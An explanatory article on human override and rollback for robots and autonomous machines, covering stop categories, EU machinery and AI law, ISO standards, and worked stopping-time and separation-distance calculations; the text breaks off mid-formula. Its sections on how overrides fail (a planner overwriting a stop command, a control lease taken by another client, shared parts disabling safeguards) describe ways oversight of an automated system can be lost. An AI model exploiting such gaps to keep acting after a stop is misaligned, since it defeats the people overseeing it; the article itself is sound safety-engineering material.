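# Human override and rollback in robots and other autonomous machines: how fast they must respond and how that is tested

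## What overriding and rolling back a machine mean

An override is a human command that takes precedence over a machine's own control. It can stop the machine, redirect it, or hand its controls to a person. The most familiar example is the red button on a factory machine. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier acceptable state, usually after something has gone wrong. The term comes from software, where engineers save a program's state and return to it when an update or a transaction fails. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones need both, because they act on their own decisions and a wrong movement can injure someone before anyone knows the cause. Both are harder to do when the program controls something with mass, momentum and a load.

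A hypothetical robot with wheels and an arm carries a tray of open glass vials at 1.5 m/s down an aisle that people also use. That is a brisk walking pace, and six times the 250 mm/s limit that the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, gives for a robot while a person close to it is teaching it movements. A remote supervisor watches through the robot's cameras over a wireless link. The robot could brake as hard as its wheels allow if the tray were empty, but when the tray is full, stopping hard enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian may throw glass and reagent across the floor.

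### From the sensors to the brakes

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes the control of such a machine as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings. A planner, or a learned policy (a model trained to turn observations into actions), selects the next action. A motion controller converts that choice into commands, and the actuators carry them out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. Stopping the robot depends heavily on two parts at the actuator end of the loop, the drives (the power electronics that feed each motor) and the brakes, which on many robots are closed by springs when they lose power.

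The parts of the loop run at different rates. Gao and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a slow policy proposes movements and a faster protection layer checks them. Policies often issue a batch of movements at once, so the robot may still be executing a decision based on an old picture of the aisle. Gao and colleagues propose giving each batch an expiry time, after which the robot does not execute it unless a new check renews it. An override also has to deal with the queued movements, because if it only stops the policy, the wheels keep turning until the queue is empty.

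A human command can enter at several points. The supervisor can give the planner a new goal, such as a different bench. A joystick can send velocities straight to the motion controller. A stop signal can stop the drives from producing torque, and a switch can cut the power so that the brakes close. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, the developer guide to its commercial four-legged robot Spot, describes separate services for sending motion commands, turning motor power on and off, and stopping the robot through software.

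An override that enters low in the chain needs fewer working components to take effect, but it also leaves fewer components to protect the load. A new goal can get the vials onto a bench, but only if the planner, the controller and the drives are all working. A power cut works even when the planner is frozen, but then only friction and the brakes keep the tray level.

### Kinds of override, and who uses them

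| Override | What the person commands | Usual user | With the vial robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Halt hazardous motion; a deliberate reset must follow | Anyone within reach, including a bystander | A pedestrian hits the red button on the chassis |
| Ordinary stop | End the current motion in the normal way | Operator | A technician ends the delivery run |
| Pause | Hold still and keep the task for later | Operator or remote supervisor | The supervisor lets a trolley cross |
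| Redirection | Change the goal or route; the machine still drives | Remote supervisor | The supervisor sends the tray to another bench |
| Takeover | Transfer active control to a person | Trained operator or supervisor | The supervisor steers by joystick |

These people know different things. The bystander may never have seen the robot and doesn't know what is in the vials, so the emergency stop must work with a single action and no menu. The operator knows the machine and stands near it. The remote supervisor knows the task but sees only what the cameras show, and every command depends on the communication link. OSHA's manual also includes programmers and maintenance workers, who sometimes have to stand within the robot's reach while the power is on.

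Requiring a reset keeps an emergency stop from ending by accident. In Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint*, an example program for Spot, a red button cuts power to all the motors, and the user must press a separate green button to release the stop. A protective stop is triggered by a sensor, for instance when a person crosses a light beam, so it is not a human override. Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics* calls for both kinds of stop on every robot system, with the emergency stop independent of the protective one.

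Revoking a machine's permission to act is also different from stopping it. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, criticises governance schemes that treat the two as equivalent. If the supervisor revokes the vial robot's authority to make deliveries while it is moving, a robot of perhaps 80 kg (an illustrative figure) is still rolling down the aisle. Under *ARC-2*, the system would request a handover to a qualified operator and make a controlled stop if the handover didn't happen in time. It would cut power immediately only if a hard safety limit were breached. That order makes sense when a few seconds are available, which they aren't if a pedestrian is two metres ahead.

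### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes three categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

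Category 0 suits a light belt conveyor, because friction stops the belt almost immediately and nothing falls when the motor loses power. Category 1 suits machines with a lot of inertia, such as a heavy spindle. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade-press article from Control Design, explains that stopping them abruptly would harm people or the machine. Its example for category 2 is hydraulic equipment whose oil must keep circulating during the stop.

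One machine may use all three stop categories. On its arms, Universal Robots assigns category 0 to faults and exceeded safety limits, category 1 to the emergency stop, and category 2 to a safeguard stop in which the arm holds its position. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, while an arm in a category 1 stop stays on the path until it stands still. Leaving the path could tilt a tray that the arm is holding level and spill the vials on it.

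Many category 0 stops use safe torque off (STO), a function that prevents the drive from producing torque in the motor. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that STO responds faster because it needs no external power contactors and no interruption of the supply voltage. It adds that STO helps to prevent an unintended start, but a motor that is already turning will coast. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* pairs STO with brake control because inertia would otherwise keep the joints rotating. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can wear the joint brakes, and advises against them unless they are unavoidable.

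Robot makers do not all pair stop categories with the same drive functions. Rainbow Robotics matches category 1 with safe stop 1 (SS1) and category 2 with safe stop 2 (SS2), while Universal Robots describes its category 2 stops as SS1 or SS2. A specification should therefore state what happens to the power, the path and the brakes, and use the label only as shorthand.

According to Gao and colleagues, the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 generally calls for category 0 or 1 emergency stops, but allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and the machine monitors its own standstill. Control Design's article is less exact and rules out leaving the power on. The exception matters for machines that need power to stay upright or to hold something up. Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt power cut makes Spot drop, so the robot's software stop has two levels. The company's *E-Stop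 Service* lists them as CUT, which removes power immediately, and SETTLE_THEN_CUT, in which the robot tries to halt and sit down first.

The vial robot's base and arm each need a defined way to stop. Husarion, a maker of wheeled robots, fits an emergency unit that can stop the robot's movement, cut power to devices the user has added, or switch off the whole robot, depending on switches inside the chassis. If the arm is powered as an added device, one wrong switch setting would stop the base cleanly but leave the arm limp. Husarion tells users to test the stop before relying on it. The exit plan, which is the approved behaviour for leaving a phase of the task when someone overrides the machine, should specify the stop that suits each phase.

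### What makes an override responsive

People who call an override responsive usually mean that it is fast. Speed has two parts: response time, from the command to its first effect on the actuators, and stopping time, from that first effect to standstill. An override must also be reliable on demand (it works when someone uses it), have authority over the machine's own commands, and be available in every operating mode. A button that takes effect in 20 ms (an illustrative figure) can still fail to meet one or more of these three requirements.

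The reliability of a stop depends partly on its communication link. Spot's software stop uses a heartbeat, in which the controlling computer must keep answering small arithmetic challenges from the robot. The robot cuts motor power if a valid answer doesn't arrive within a set time. A stop command travels quickly while the link works, but if the link is dead, the command never arrives and the robot stops only when the timeout expires. For the endpoint whose communications the firmware verifies, Boston Dynamics permits timeouts of up to 65,530 seconds, a little over 18 hours. This is a maximum, not a recommendation, but an operator couldn't tell from the feel of the button which value the installer chose. Shared parts can also make a stop unreliable. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure in scheduling, memory, power or state estimation can disable a policy and its safeguards together.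 If the vial robot's stop signal passes through the computer that runs the planner, a frozen planner may also disable the stop button.

Failures of authority are harder to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that the vial robot's planner issues a new velocity ten times a second and the supervisor's stop enters the same channel as a single command of zero. The robot obeys the supervisor for a tenth of a second and then obeys the planner again. Spot guards against competing commands with a lease, a token that marks which client is in control. According to the documentation of DroneDeploy, whose software operates Spot, the robot accepts many commands only from the lease holder, and DroneDeploy's software can take the lease by force from another client. So a supervisor's redirection can arrive quickly and still have no effect if the supervisor doesn't hold the lease, and a supervisor who does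 hold it can lose it to another program.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough arrangement, in which the planning software may only propose actions and a separate layer decides whether to continue, pause, stop, roll back or hand over to a person. The paper proves that no request can bypass this layer, and an audit of its simulation logs found no bypass. But the proof assumes that the actuators accept commands only from that layer, and the simulation had the same architecture. An engineer would have to establish that this assumption holds on a real robot with a maintenance port, a joystick receiver and a cloud client.

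Problems with availability are the easiest to miss, because people test machines in the mode they normally run them in. *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of ABB's manual for its IRC5 robot controller, lists one protective-stop input that acts only in automatic mode and another that acts in both automatic and manual mode. An extra stop button connected to the automatic-only input would pass every test in production but do nothing for a technician working in manual mode. Manual work can also be fast. The guide to industrial robots from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, describes a test mode, T2, in which skilled staff can select high speed. OSHA's manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing and maintenance. A stop's availability can also change between software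 versions. Up to version 3.2, Spot would not power its motors until someone had set up the software stop service; from version 3.3 it can operate without that service. The robot can also have hardware stops, but a site that relied on the software button would have to check that it still works.

### Why restoring the software does not restore the world

A safe state is a condition of the machine and its surroundings in which the risk stays acceptable without further action. Stopping a machine does not always put it in a safe state. Gao and colleagues note that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall. If the vial robot stops in the middle of the aisle with its arm extended, it becomes an obstacle carrying open glass vials.

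After a machine stops, its operator may be tempted to load an earlier state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of rollback in software agents, describes a checkpoint as a record of the states of a chosen set of processes, *K*. Restoring the checkpoint returns those processes to their recorded states but leaves everything outside the system, *W*, as it is at the moment of rollback. This is true even if *K* includes every process in the system. *W* includes mailboxes and payment systems for a software agent, and the floor, the people and the liquid for the vial robot.

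Suppose a hard stop tips one vial over, and an engineer restores the planner's state from ten seconds earlier. The restored record shows every vial upright and the robot 15 m further back. Both entries are wrong, and the restoration has made the situation worse because the robot's software has lost the evidence of the spill. Driving back those 15 m would be a new action among people who have moved in the meantime. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) expresses the distinction as "DigitalRollback ≠ PhysicalCompensation", meaning that after a real event, people and machines can only take further actions that repair or offset the consequence. Here, compensation would be mopping the floor and drawing a fresh sample.

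Simulators do allow true rollback, and one experiment gives some idea of how much it helps. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots through their sensors alone. Unlimited resets with saved states raised its success rate from 28% to 53%, and 66% of those successes started from a saved state, which let the model retry a hard stage without repeating the whole task. The figures do not separate the effect of saved states from that of unlimited retries. A robot working in an aisle has neither, and a single mistake can end its attempt, as in *HarnessPAI* (2026), where a robot arm knocks over a pot and cannot undo the mistake.

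Recovery, the wider and more useful goal, means reaching any state from which the task can continue or end safely, whether or not the system has been there before. Gao and colleagues distinguish between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming it, and they warn that achieving one does not guarantee the next. The vial robot could recover by setting the tray on the nearest bench and calling a technician, without returning to any earlier state.

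*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a robot is turning the cap of a vial when the cap slips. Moving the arm back to its previous pose does not restore the earlier situation, since the cap may have shifted and the threads may have partly disengaged. The robot should first keep the vial supported and limit any further force on it, then gather evidence through a new view or a gentle probe before choosing how to continue. If the cause stays unclear, it should stop or ask for help. Some errors cannot be reversed at all. Restoring an earlier software version will not separate a wrong reagent that has already been mixed in, so the checks have to happen before pouring.

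The same work proposes defining checkpoints for long tasks by physical outcomes the system has verified, and storing them outside the policy's temporary memory. For the vial robot, a checkpoint might record each sample's identity, its measured volume, and whether the tray was complete when it left the bench. After an override, the robot or a technician can compare the tray with that record before anything moves again.

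## What the law and the standards require of an override

A company that sells the vial robot in Europe has to obey the law and will probably also follow several standards. Standards are voluntary documents from bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its electrical counterpart. When the European Union recognises a standard as harmonised, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

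### The Machinery Regulation

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive of 2006. The consolidated text of May 2026 gives that date, and the amendments of July 2026 do not change it. The duties fall on the manufacturer, which includes a company that builds a robot for its own use. The regulation does not cover motor vehicles, means of transport by air, or military and police machines, so makers of driverless cars and most drones need to consult other rules, such as the UN's driving rules. It also exempts machinery built specially for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A one-off prototype of the vial robot might qualify for that exemption, but a product sold to hospitals would not.

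Annex III requires a machine to have at least one emergency stop device, unless the device would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Portable hand-held machines are also exempt. The device must "stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and it must work in every operating mode. The stop command must persist until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not itself restart the machine, only permit a restart. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't use one in place of a guard.

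Annex III also requires that, where a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A planner that overwrites the supervisor's stop a tenth of a second later would break that rule. Annex III also forbids the machine to drop or eject any piece it is holding. The vial robot must therefore stop quickly and keep the glass on the tray, and its manufacturer has to settle any conflict between the two in the risk assessment.

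The general rules on stopping, including emergency stops, do not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery, so they cover the vial robot's arm but not its wheels. For the wheels, the manufacturer must provide braking that ensures safety under all the loads, speeds, floors and gradients that the design allows. A remote-controlled machine must also stop automatically and immediately in four situations: the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives "within a specified time", which the manufacturer chooses. The last situation calls for a watchdog, a timer that triggers a protective action when an expected signal fails to arrive.

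### What a remote supervisor may do

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that perform their own safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function, which is a remote link that lets a person receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and alert them to present or impending dangerous situations.

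Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor could therefore send the vial robot to the nearest clear bench after a spill, but probably not to a different laboratory because a customer has changed an order. Steering by joystick isn't on the list of permitted orders. The Regulation's definition of a driver includes a person who guides a machine by remote control, so a supervisor who steers with a joystick probably becomes a driver. The manufacturer would then also have to meet the rules for remote control, under which the machine may respond only to the intended control units. This is a plausible reading, not settled law.

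The function may allow these orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and while the protective devices are operational. Taken literally, this would disable the remote stop button when the cameras fail, which is one of the times a supervisor would most want it. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the robot stop itself when the video drops out. Other provisions also favor this design. A failed connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the control system has to perform the safety functions by itself even while a supervisor is giving orders. In an aisle that people use, the robot also has to detect them, because the supervisor's stop can't be their main protection.

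Record-keeping is one place where Annex III does contain figures. The control system of a machine whose behaviour can evolve must be able to record the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must last for a year. For machinery in general, logs of interventions and of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. (Road vehicles have their own rules on software updates, in UN Regulation 156.)

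### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems the Act classes as "high-risk" to design them so that people can oversee them. The wording from before the 2026 amendments, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The overseer must also have a stop button, or something equivalent, that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state".

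This requires more than an off switch, because a robot that is simply switched off might drop the tray it is carrying. The article sets no time limit, and its mention of reversing an output suits credit decisions better than physical actions.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed when Article 14 applies and which products it covers. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other safety laws. The European Union also moved the Machinery Regulation into a section of the Act's Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not among them. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2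 August 2028.

This change was disputed. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated products that contain AI, arguing that they were already heavily regulated and a second layer would duplicate costs. The legislators moved only machinery in the end. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes even that amendment as a late proposal that long remained contentious. The duplication argument has some merit, since Annex III already contains rules on stopping and supervision. But the change means that a manufacturer designing the vial robot for sale in 2027 doesn't yet have the final wording of the AI requirements that will apply in 2028.

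Those requirements may not apply to every learned part of the robot. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, which excludes AI that serves only automation, convenience or performance. A learned pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes would be a safety component, but the planner that picks the route probably would not, even though it is the part a supervisor is most likely to want to override.

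### ISO 13850, ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1

ISO 13850 (2015) is the standard for the emergency stop function. Like Annex III, it requires the stop to be available at all times, to take priority over other functions in every mode, and to hold until a person resets it. It is more specific than Annex III about the engineering, requiring a category 0 or category 1 stop, depending on the risk assessment, and at least performance level c, a grade of reliability explained below. It does not set a maximum stopping time. The limit to categories 0 and 1 is a problem for robots that fall over without power, which a planned standard for balancing robots is meant to address.

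ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. It fits the vial robot's arm better than its base, because driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. A robot needs both an emergency stop and a protective stop. The 2011 edition used performance level d as the default for safety-related controls, while the 2025 edition is more explicit about what each safety function needs. A contract should therefore name the edition. Neither edition sets one time limit for all robots, but ISO 10218 has long required manufacturers to publish stopping times and distances for different speeds, loads and arm extensions. Manufacturers measure both from the stop signal, so the published time includes part of the response time as well as the stopping time.

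ISO 13849-1 covers how reliable a safety function must be. The designer first judges how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. These judgments determine the required performance level, from a to e. The designer must then show that the design reaches that level, based on the circuit's structure, the reliability of its components, the share of dangerous faults it detects, and its protection against common-cause failures (single events that disable several protections at once). Each level corresponds to a range of average dangerous failures per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that can prevent the safety function from working.

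| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit for 1,000 machines running all year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 876 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 88 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 9 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

The right-hand column is arithmetic from the upper end of each band (8,760 hours a year), rounded to whole failures.

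The figure for level d is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, so it doesn't mean that one button press in a million fails. The chance that a press fails depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed. If only a periodic test would reveal the fault, the chance that the function is not working at a random moment is roughly *λT*/2, where *λ* is the dangerous failure rate per hour and *T* is the number of hours between tests. At the upper limit of level d, a yearly test gives 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.4%, and a monthly test gives about 0.04%. Circuits built to level d usually detect many of their own faults, so the real figure should be lower.

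A performance level also doesn't specify how fast a stop must be. A stop that takes four seconds can reach level e if it does so reliably. Under ISO 13849-1, the designer determines the response time where the risk assessment shows that it matters.

### Control as a change of state: ISO/IEC TS 8200

The broadest of these documents is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification that offers voluntary guidance to any organisation that develops or uses automated AI systems. ISO/IEC sells the full text. The free preview ends early in clause 6 and includes only the headings of the detailed clauses on transferring control, its cost, uncertainty and verification.

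Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to a controller, which may be a person or another external agent, and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The vial robot could meet only the second condition. If the supervisor's screen shows "delivery in progress" but not whether the arm is holding a full tray, the supervisor can stop the robot but can't tell which kind of stop to use.

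The specification recommends that designers define states that operators can observe, that last long enough to test, and that a known set of operations can reach. According to the specification, this may be impossible to do completely for deep learning, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance. Its definitions therefore class uncertain states as unsafe. They also separate safety from performance. A system may work as specified in an unsafe state, or fail to work in a safe one, as when a vial robot is parked at a bench with a crashed planner.

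In these definitions, a transfer of control hands over control points, such as switches, functions or signal receivers, but doesn't include using them. A test that stops the clock when the supervisor's joystick becomes active leaves out the time before the supervisor does anything useful with it. The cost of control includes time, space, energy, material and effects on the surroundings, which for the vial robot would include broken glass. The robot may have no confirmation that the supervisor has accepted control, and the supervisor may not know which queued movements the robot will still carry out. The headings on verification cover functional tests, non-functional tests and retrospective validation, and the annexes contain example reports.

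Some of the general framework suits software better than moving machines. When a system fails to reach the state that a controller requested, TS 8200 suggests that it can revert to its original state and then either retry or stay there. If a robot driving down the aisle at 1.5 m/s fails to stop, reverting to its original state would mean continuing to drive at that speed. TS 8200 does warn that some side effects cannot be reversed, particularly in manufacturing and material processing.

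The document is no more exact about time than the machine standards. According to its introduction, a transfer of control should ideally happen within "reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". The preview also lists three conditions for effective control, none of them specifically about speed: acceptable side effects, the right set of control points, and control that works as intended.

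### Why almost none of them gives a time

| Text | Who has to follow it | From | What it requires on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, emergency stop | Manufacturers | 20 January 2027 | "As quickly as possible" |
| Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled travel | Manufacturers | 20 January 2027 | Immediate stop; "a specified time" for a missing signal |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; for machinery, through new rules due by August 2028 | Nothing |
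| ISO 13850 | Voluntary | 2015 edition | Left to the risk assessment |
| ISO 10218 | Voluntary | 2025 edition | No general limit; manufacturers publish stopping data |
| ISO 13849-1 | Voluntary | 2023 edition | Response time where the risk assessment needs it |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | April 2024 | "Reasonable" time, in the introduction |

None of these texts sets a maximum time in seconds for every machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation does give figures for some purposes. For example, presses need special assessment procedures if their moving parts can travel more than 6 mm at more than 30 mm/s. Yet even for woodworking machines, where a hand may touch a blade that is still spinning down, the Regulation requires only a brake that stops the tool in "a sufficiently short time". Figures are more common in standards for a single type of machine. European standards for circular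 saws, for instance, have used a limit of 10 seconds for a braked blade. ISO 13855 gives a method for relating stopping time to the distance between a person and the hazard, rather than a fixed limit.

There is a good case for leaving the time open, because a limit that is too strict for one robot can be too lax for another. If the law required every mobile robot to stop within half a second, the vial robot would have to brake from 1.5 m/s at an average of 3 m/s². Under steady braking at that rate, the liquid in the vials would settle at a slope of about 17 degrees. The same limit would hardly constrain a robot moving at 0.2 m/s, even if its arm was holding a blade next to someone's hand. The European Union's stated reason for trusting manufacturers with the assessment is that they know the design and the production process in detail.

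Manufacturers have to pay for better brakes, and they can read "as quickly as possible" as "as quickly as this design can manage". A robot with poor brakes then complies even if it stops slowly. The general duty to reduce risk should prevent that, but an inspector who objects has to dispute the whole risk assessment instead of timing the stop. "A specified time" is an even weaker requirement, because the 18-hour maximum that Boston Dynamics permits for one of Spot's software-stop timeouts would count as one. Buyers also can't compare the stopping times of two robots if both manufacturers promise only a prompt stop.

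On balance, the general texts are right not to set figures for response time and stopping time, but they should require manufacturers to publish them, as ISO 10218 already does for robot arms. In Annex III, the European Union requires makers of hand-held machines to state in the instructions how much vibration reaches the user's hands and arms, and the uncertainty of that measurement. Its rules on control systems don't require the same for response time or stopping time. Until they do, a buyer of the vial robot would have to require these figures in the contract, along with the load, speed and floor for which they hold.

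## Working out how fast an override must be

The general texts leave the time limit to the manufacturer, who has to derive it for each machine from the harm the machine could do. An override is fast enough if the time from the appearance of the hazard to standstill is shorter than the time the hazard takes to cause harm. When a pedestrian steps in front of the vial robot, a picture has to reach the supervisor, who must notice the pedestrian, decide to stop the robot and press the button. The command then has to cross the network, the controller has to pass it to the drives, and the wheels have to stop.

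### A time budget for the vial robot

An engineer can give each step a share of the available time. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled from 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the supervisor | 0.2 s | 0.30 m |
| Supervisor notices the pedestrian | 0.4 s | 0.60 m |
| Supervisor decides to stop the robot | 0.2 s | 0.30 m |
| Supervisor presses the button | 0.2 s | 0.30 m |
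| Command crosses the network | 0.1 s | 0.15 m |
| Controller acts on it | 0.1 s | 0.15 m |
| Robot brakes to standstill | 0.75 s | 0.56 m |
| Total | 1.95 s | 2.36 m |

The human time, which covers the steps up to the button press, is 1.0 s. The response time, made up of transmission and controller delay, is 0.2 s. It would be longer if the robot first had to finish movements that a learned policy had queued. The robot covers 1.5 m, almost two-thirds of the total distance, before the supervisor has pressed the button. A test timed from the button press would leave out that distance and record only 0.95 s and 0.86 m.

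For some harms, the engineer can compare the time budget directly with a deadline in seconds. If the first vial slides off a tilting tray after 1.2 s (again illustrative), an override that takes 1.95 s is too slow. Collisions are easier to handle as distances, because the robot covers the remaining gap more slowly once it starts braking.

### The distance formula

The distance a machine needs is

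d = v(t_human + t_response) + v²/(2a)

where *d* is the distance the machine travels between the appearance of the hazard and standstill, and *v* is its speed when the hazard appears. The human time, t_human, runs from the appearance of the hazard to the command, so it includes any delay in the video. The response time is t_response, and *a* is the deceleration once the robot starts to brake. The first term is the distance covered at full speed while nothing has yet changed. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

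With illustrative values of v = 1.5 m/s, t_human = 1.0 s, t_response = 0.2 s and a = 2 m/s², the robot travels 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.80 m before it starts braking and 2.25/4 = 0.56 m while braking, so it needs 2.36 m to stop.

If the network delay grows by 0.4 s, the robot travels another 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 m before it brakes, and the total rises to 2.96 m. Doubling the deceleration to 4 m/s² would save only 0.28 m, so better brakes would not make up for the delay. The load also limits this robot's braking before the tyres do, because at 4 m/s² the liquid in the vials would settle at a slope of about 22 degrees instead of 12.

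The formula also gives a speed limit. Suppose that at a blind corner the supervisor can't see a pedestrian until the robot is 1.5 m away. Writing *D* for the gap and *t* for the sum of the two delays, the highest speed that fits is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)

With t = 1.2 s, this gives −2.4 + √(5.76 + 6), or about 1.03 m/s. The slower network adds 0.4 s, which reduces the robot's speed at every such corner by about a fifth, to 0.83 m/s.

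Often the speed is already fixed, and the engineer needs to specify a limit on response time instead. Rearranging the formula gives t_response ≤ (D − v²/(2a))/v − t_human. At 1.5 m/s with a 3 m gap, the limit is about 0.6 s, which is a realistic target for a wireless link. With a 1.5 m gap, it is about −0.4 s. A negative limit means no network or controller is fast enough, so the engineer has to lower the speed, widen the gap or take the person out of the sequence.

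These figures are for a pedestrian who stands still. A pedestrian who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 3.12 m in the same 1.95 s, so the two must be 5.48 m apart when the hazard appears.

### The separation distance in ISO 13855

ISO 13855 deals with people who walk towards a hazard. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), tells designers how far from a hazard to place a protective device such as a light curtain or a laser scanner. The clock starts when the sensor trips, so the calculation includes no human reaction time. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

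S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

*S* is the minimum separation distance between the protective device and the hazard zone. *K* is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. If using 2,000 mm/s gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, but the result must be at least 500 mm. *S* must never be less than 100 mm.

*T* is the time from when the sensor trips until the risk has fallen to the intended level. ISO calls it the "overall system response time", although it includes the stopping time. A supplier who quotes a "response time" of 0.2 s may therefore mean either the delay before braking or the total time to stop, and a buyer should ask which.

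D_DS is the reaching distance, meaning how far part of a body can get through or past the device before it trips. *Z* covers errors in measuring positions and other effects that depend on the application, such as brakes losing torque. The 2010 edition had a single term, *C*, for the intrusion distance, and many papers still use it.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) works through the formula for a camera system or 3D scanner mounted above a robot, with K = 1,600 mm/s, T = 0.3 s and 50 mm for uncertainty about the person's position. A system that can detect an object 70 mm across needs a separation of 1,450 mm, because it may miss an outstretched arm, which can reach 850 mm into the zone. A system that can detect an object 55 mm across needs only 973 mm, because it detects the arm once the forearm is inside. The finer sensor reduces the separation by 477 mm, nearly as much as the 480 mm that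 the person walks during *T*. An engineer who wants a smaller zone should therefore check the sensor's resolution before paying for faster brakes.

The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall, anyone under 14, or protection against ejected solids and fluids. A vial robot in a hospital may encounter all of these, since visitors bring children, staff run to emergencies, and glass thrown from the tray can travel further than the robot itself. A nurse running at 3 m/s (an illustrative figure) covers nearly twice the distance that the formula allows for a walking person in the same time.

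### Speed and separation monitoring

A fixed distance suits a hazard that stays in one place. For moving machines, the 2024 edition added a dynamic separation distance, and Pilz gives a version for cases where the person's walking direction is unknown. This version adds the distance the machine travels, which is its starting speed multiplied by *T*, minus the distance saved by braking, plus an allowance for a machine that is still accelerating when the sensor trips.

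If the vial robot holds a constant speed until it brakes, the added term equals v × t_response + v²/(2a), which is the distance formula without the human time. If a scanner on the robot triggers the brakes with the same 0.2 s delay, the robot travels 0.86 m and the pedestrian travels 1.6 m/s × 0.95 s = 1.52 m. They therefore need 2.38 m between them, plus the reaching distance and the uncertainties. They needed 5.48 m when the stop depended on the supervisor.

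Speed and separation monitoring applies this reasoning continuously. A sensor system tracks the distance between person and robot, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance falls below the required minimum. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, set out the method. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took over part of that specification. It also reports that the first part of the new edition excludes applications on mobile platforms, so the maker of the vial robot would be borrowing the method to control the robot's driving.

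The protective distance has six parts:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

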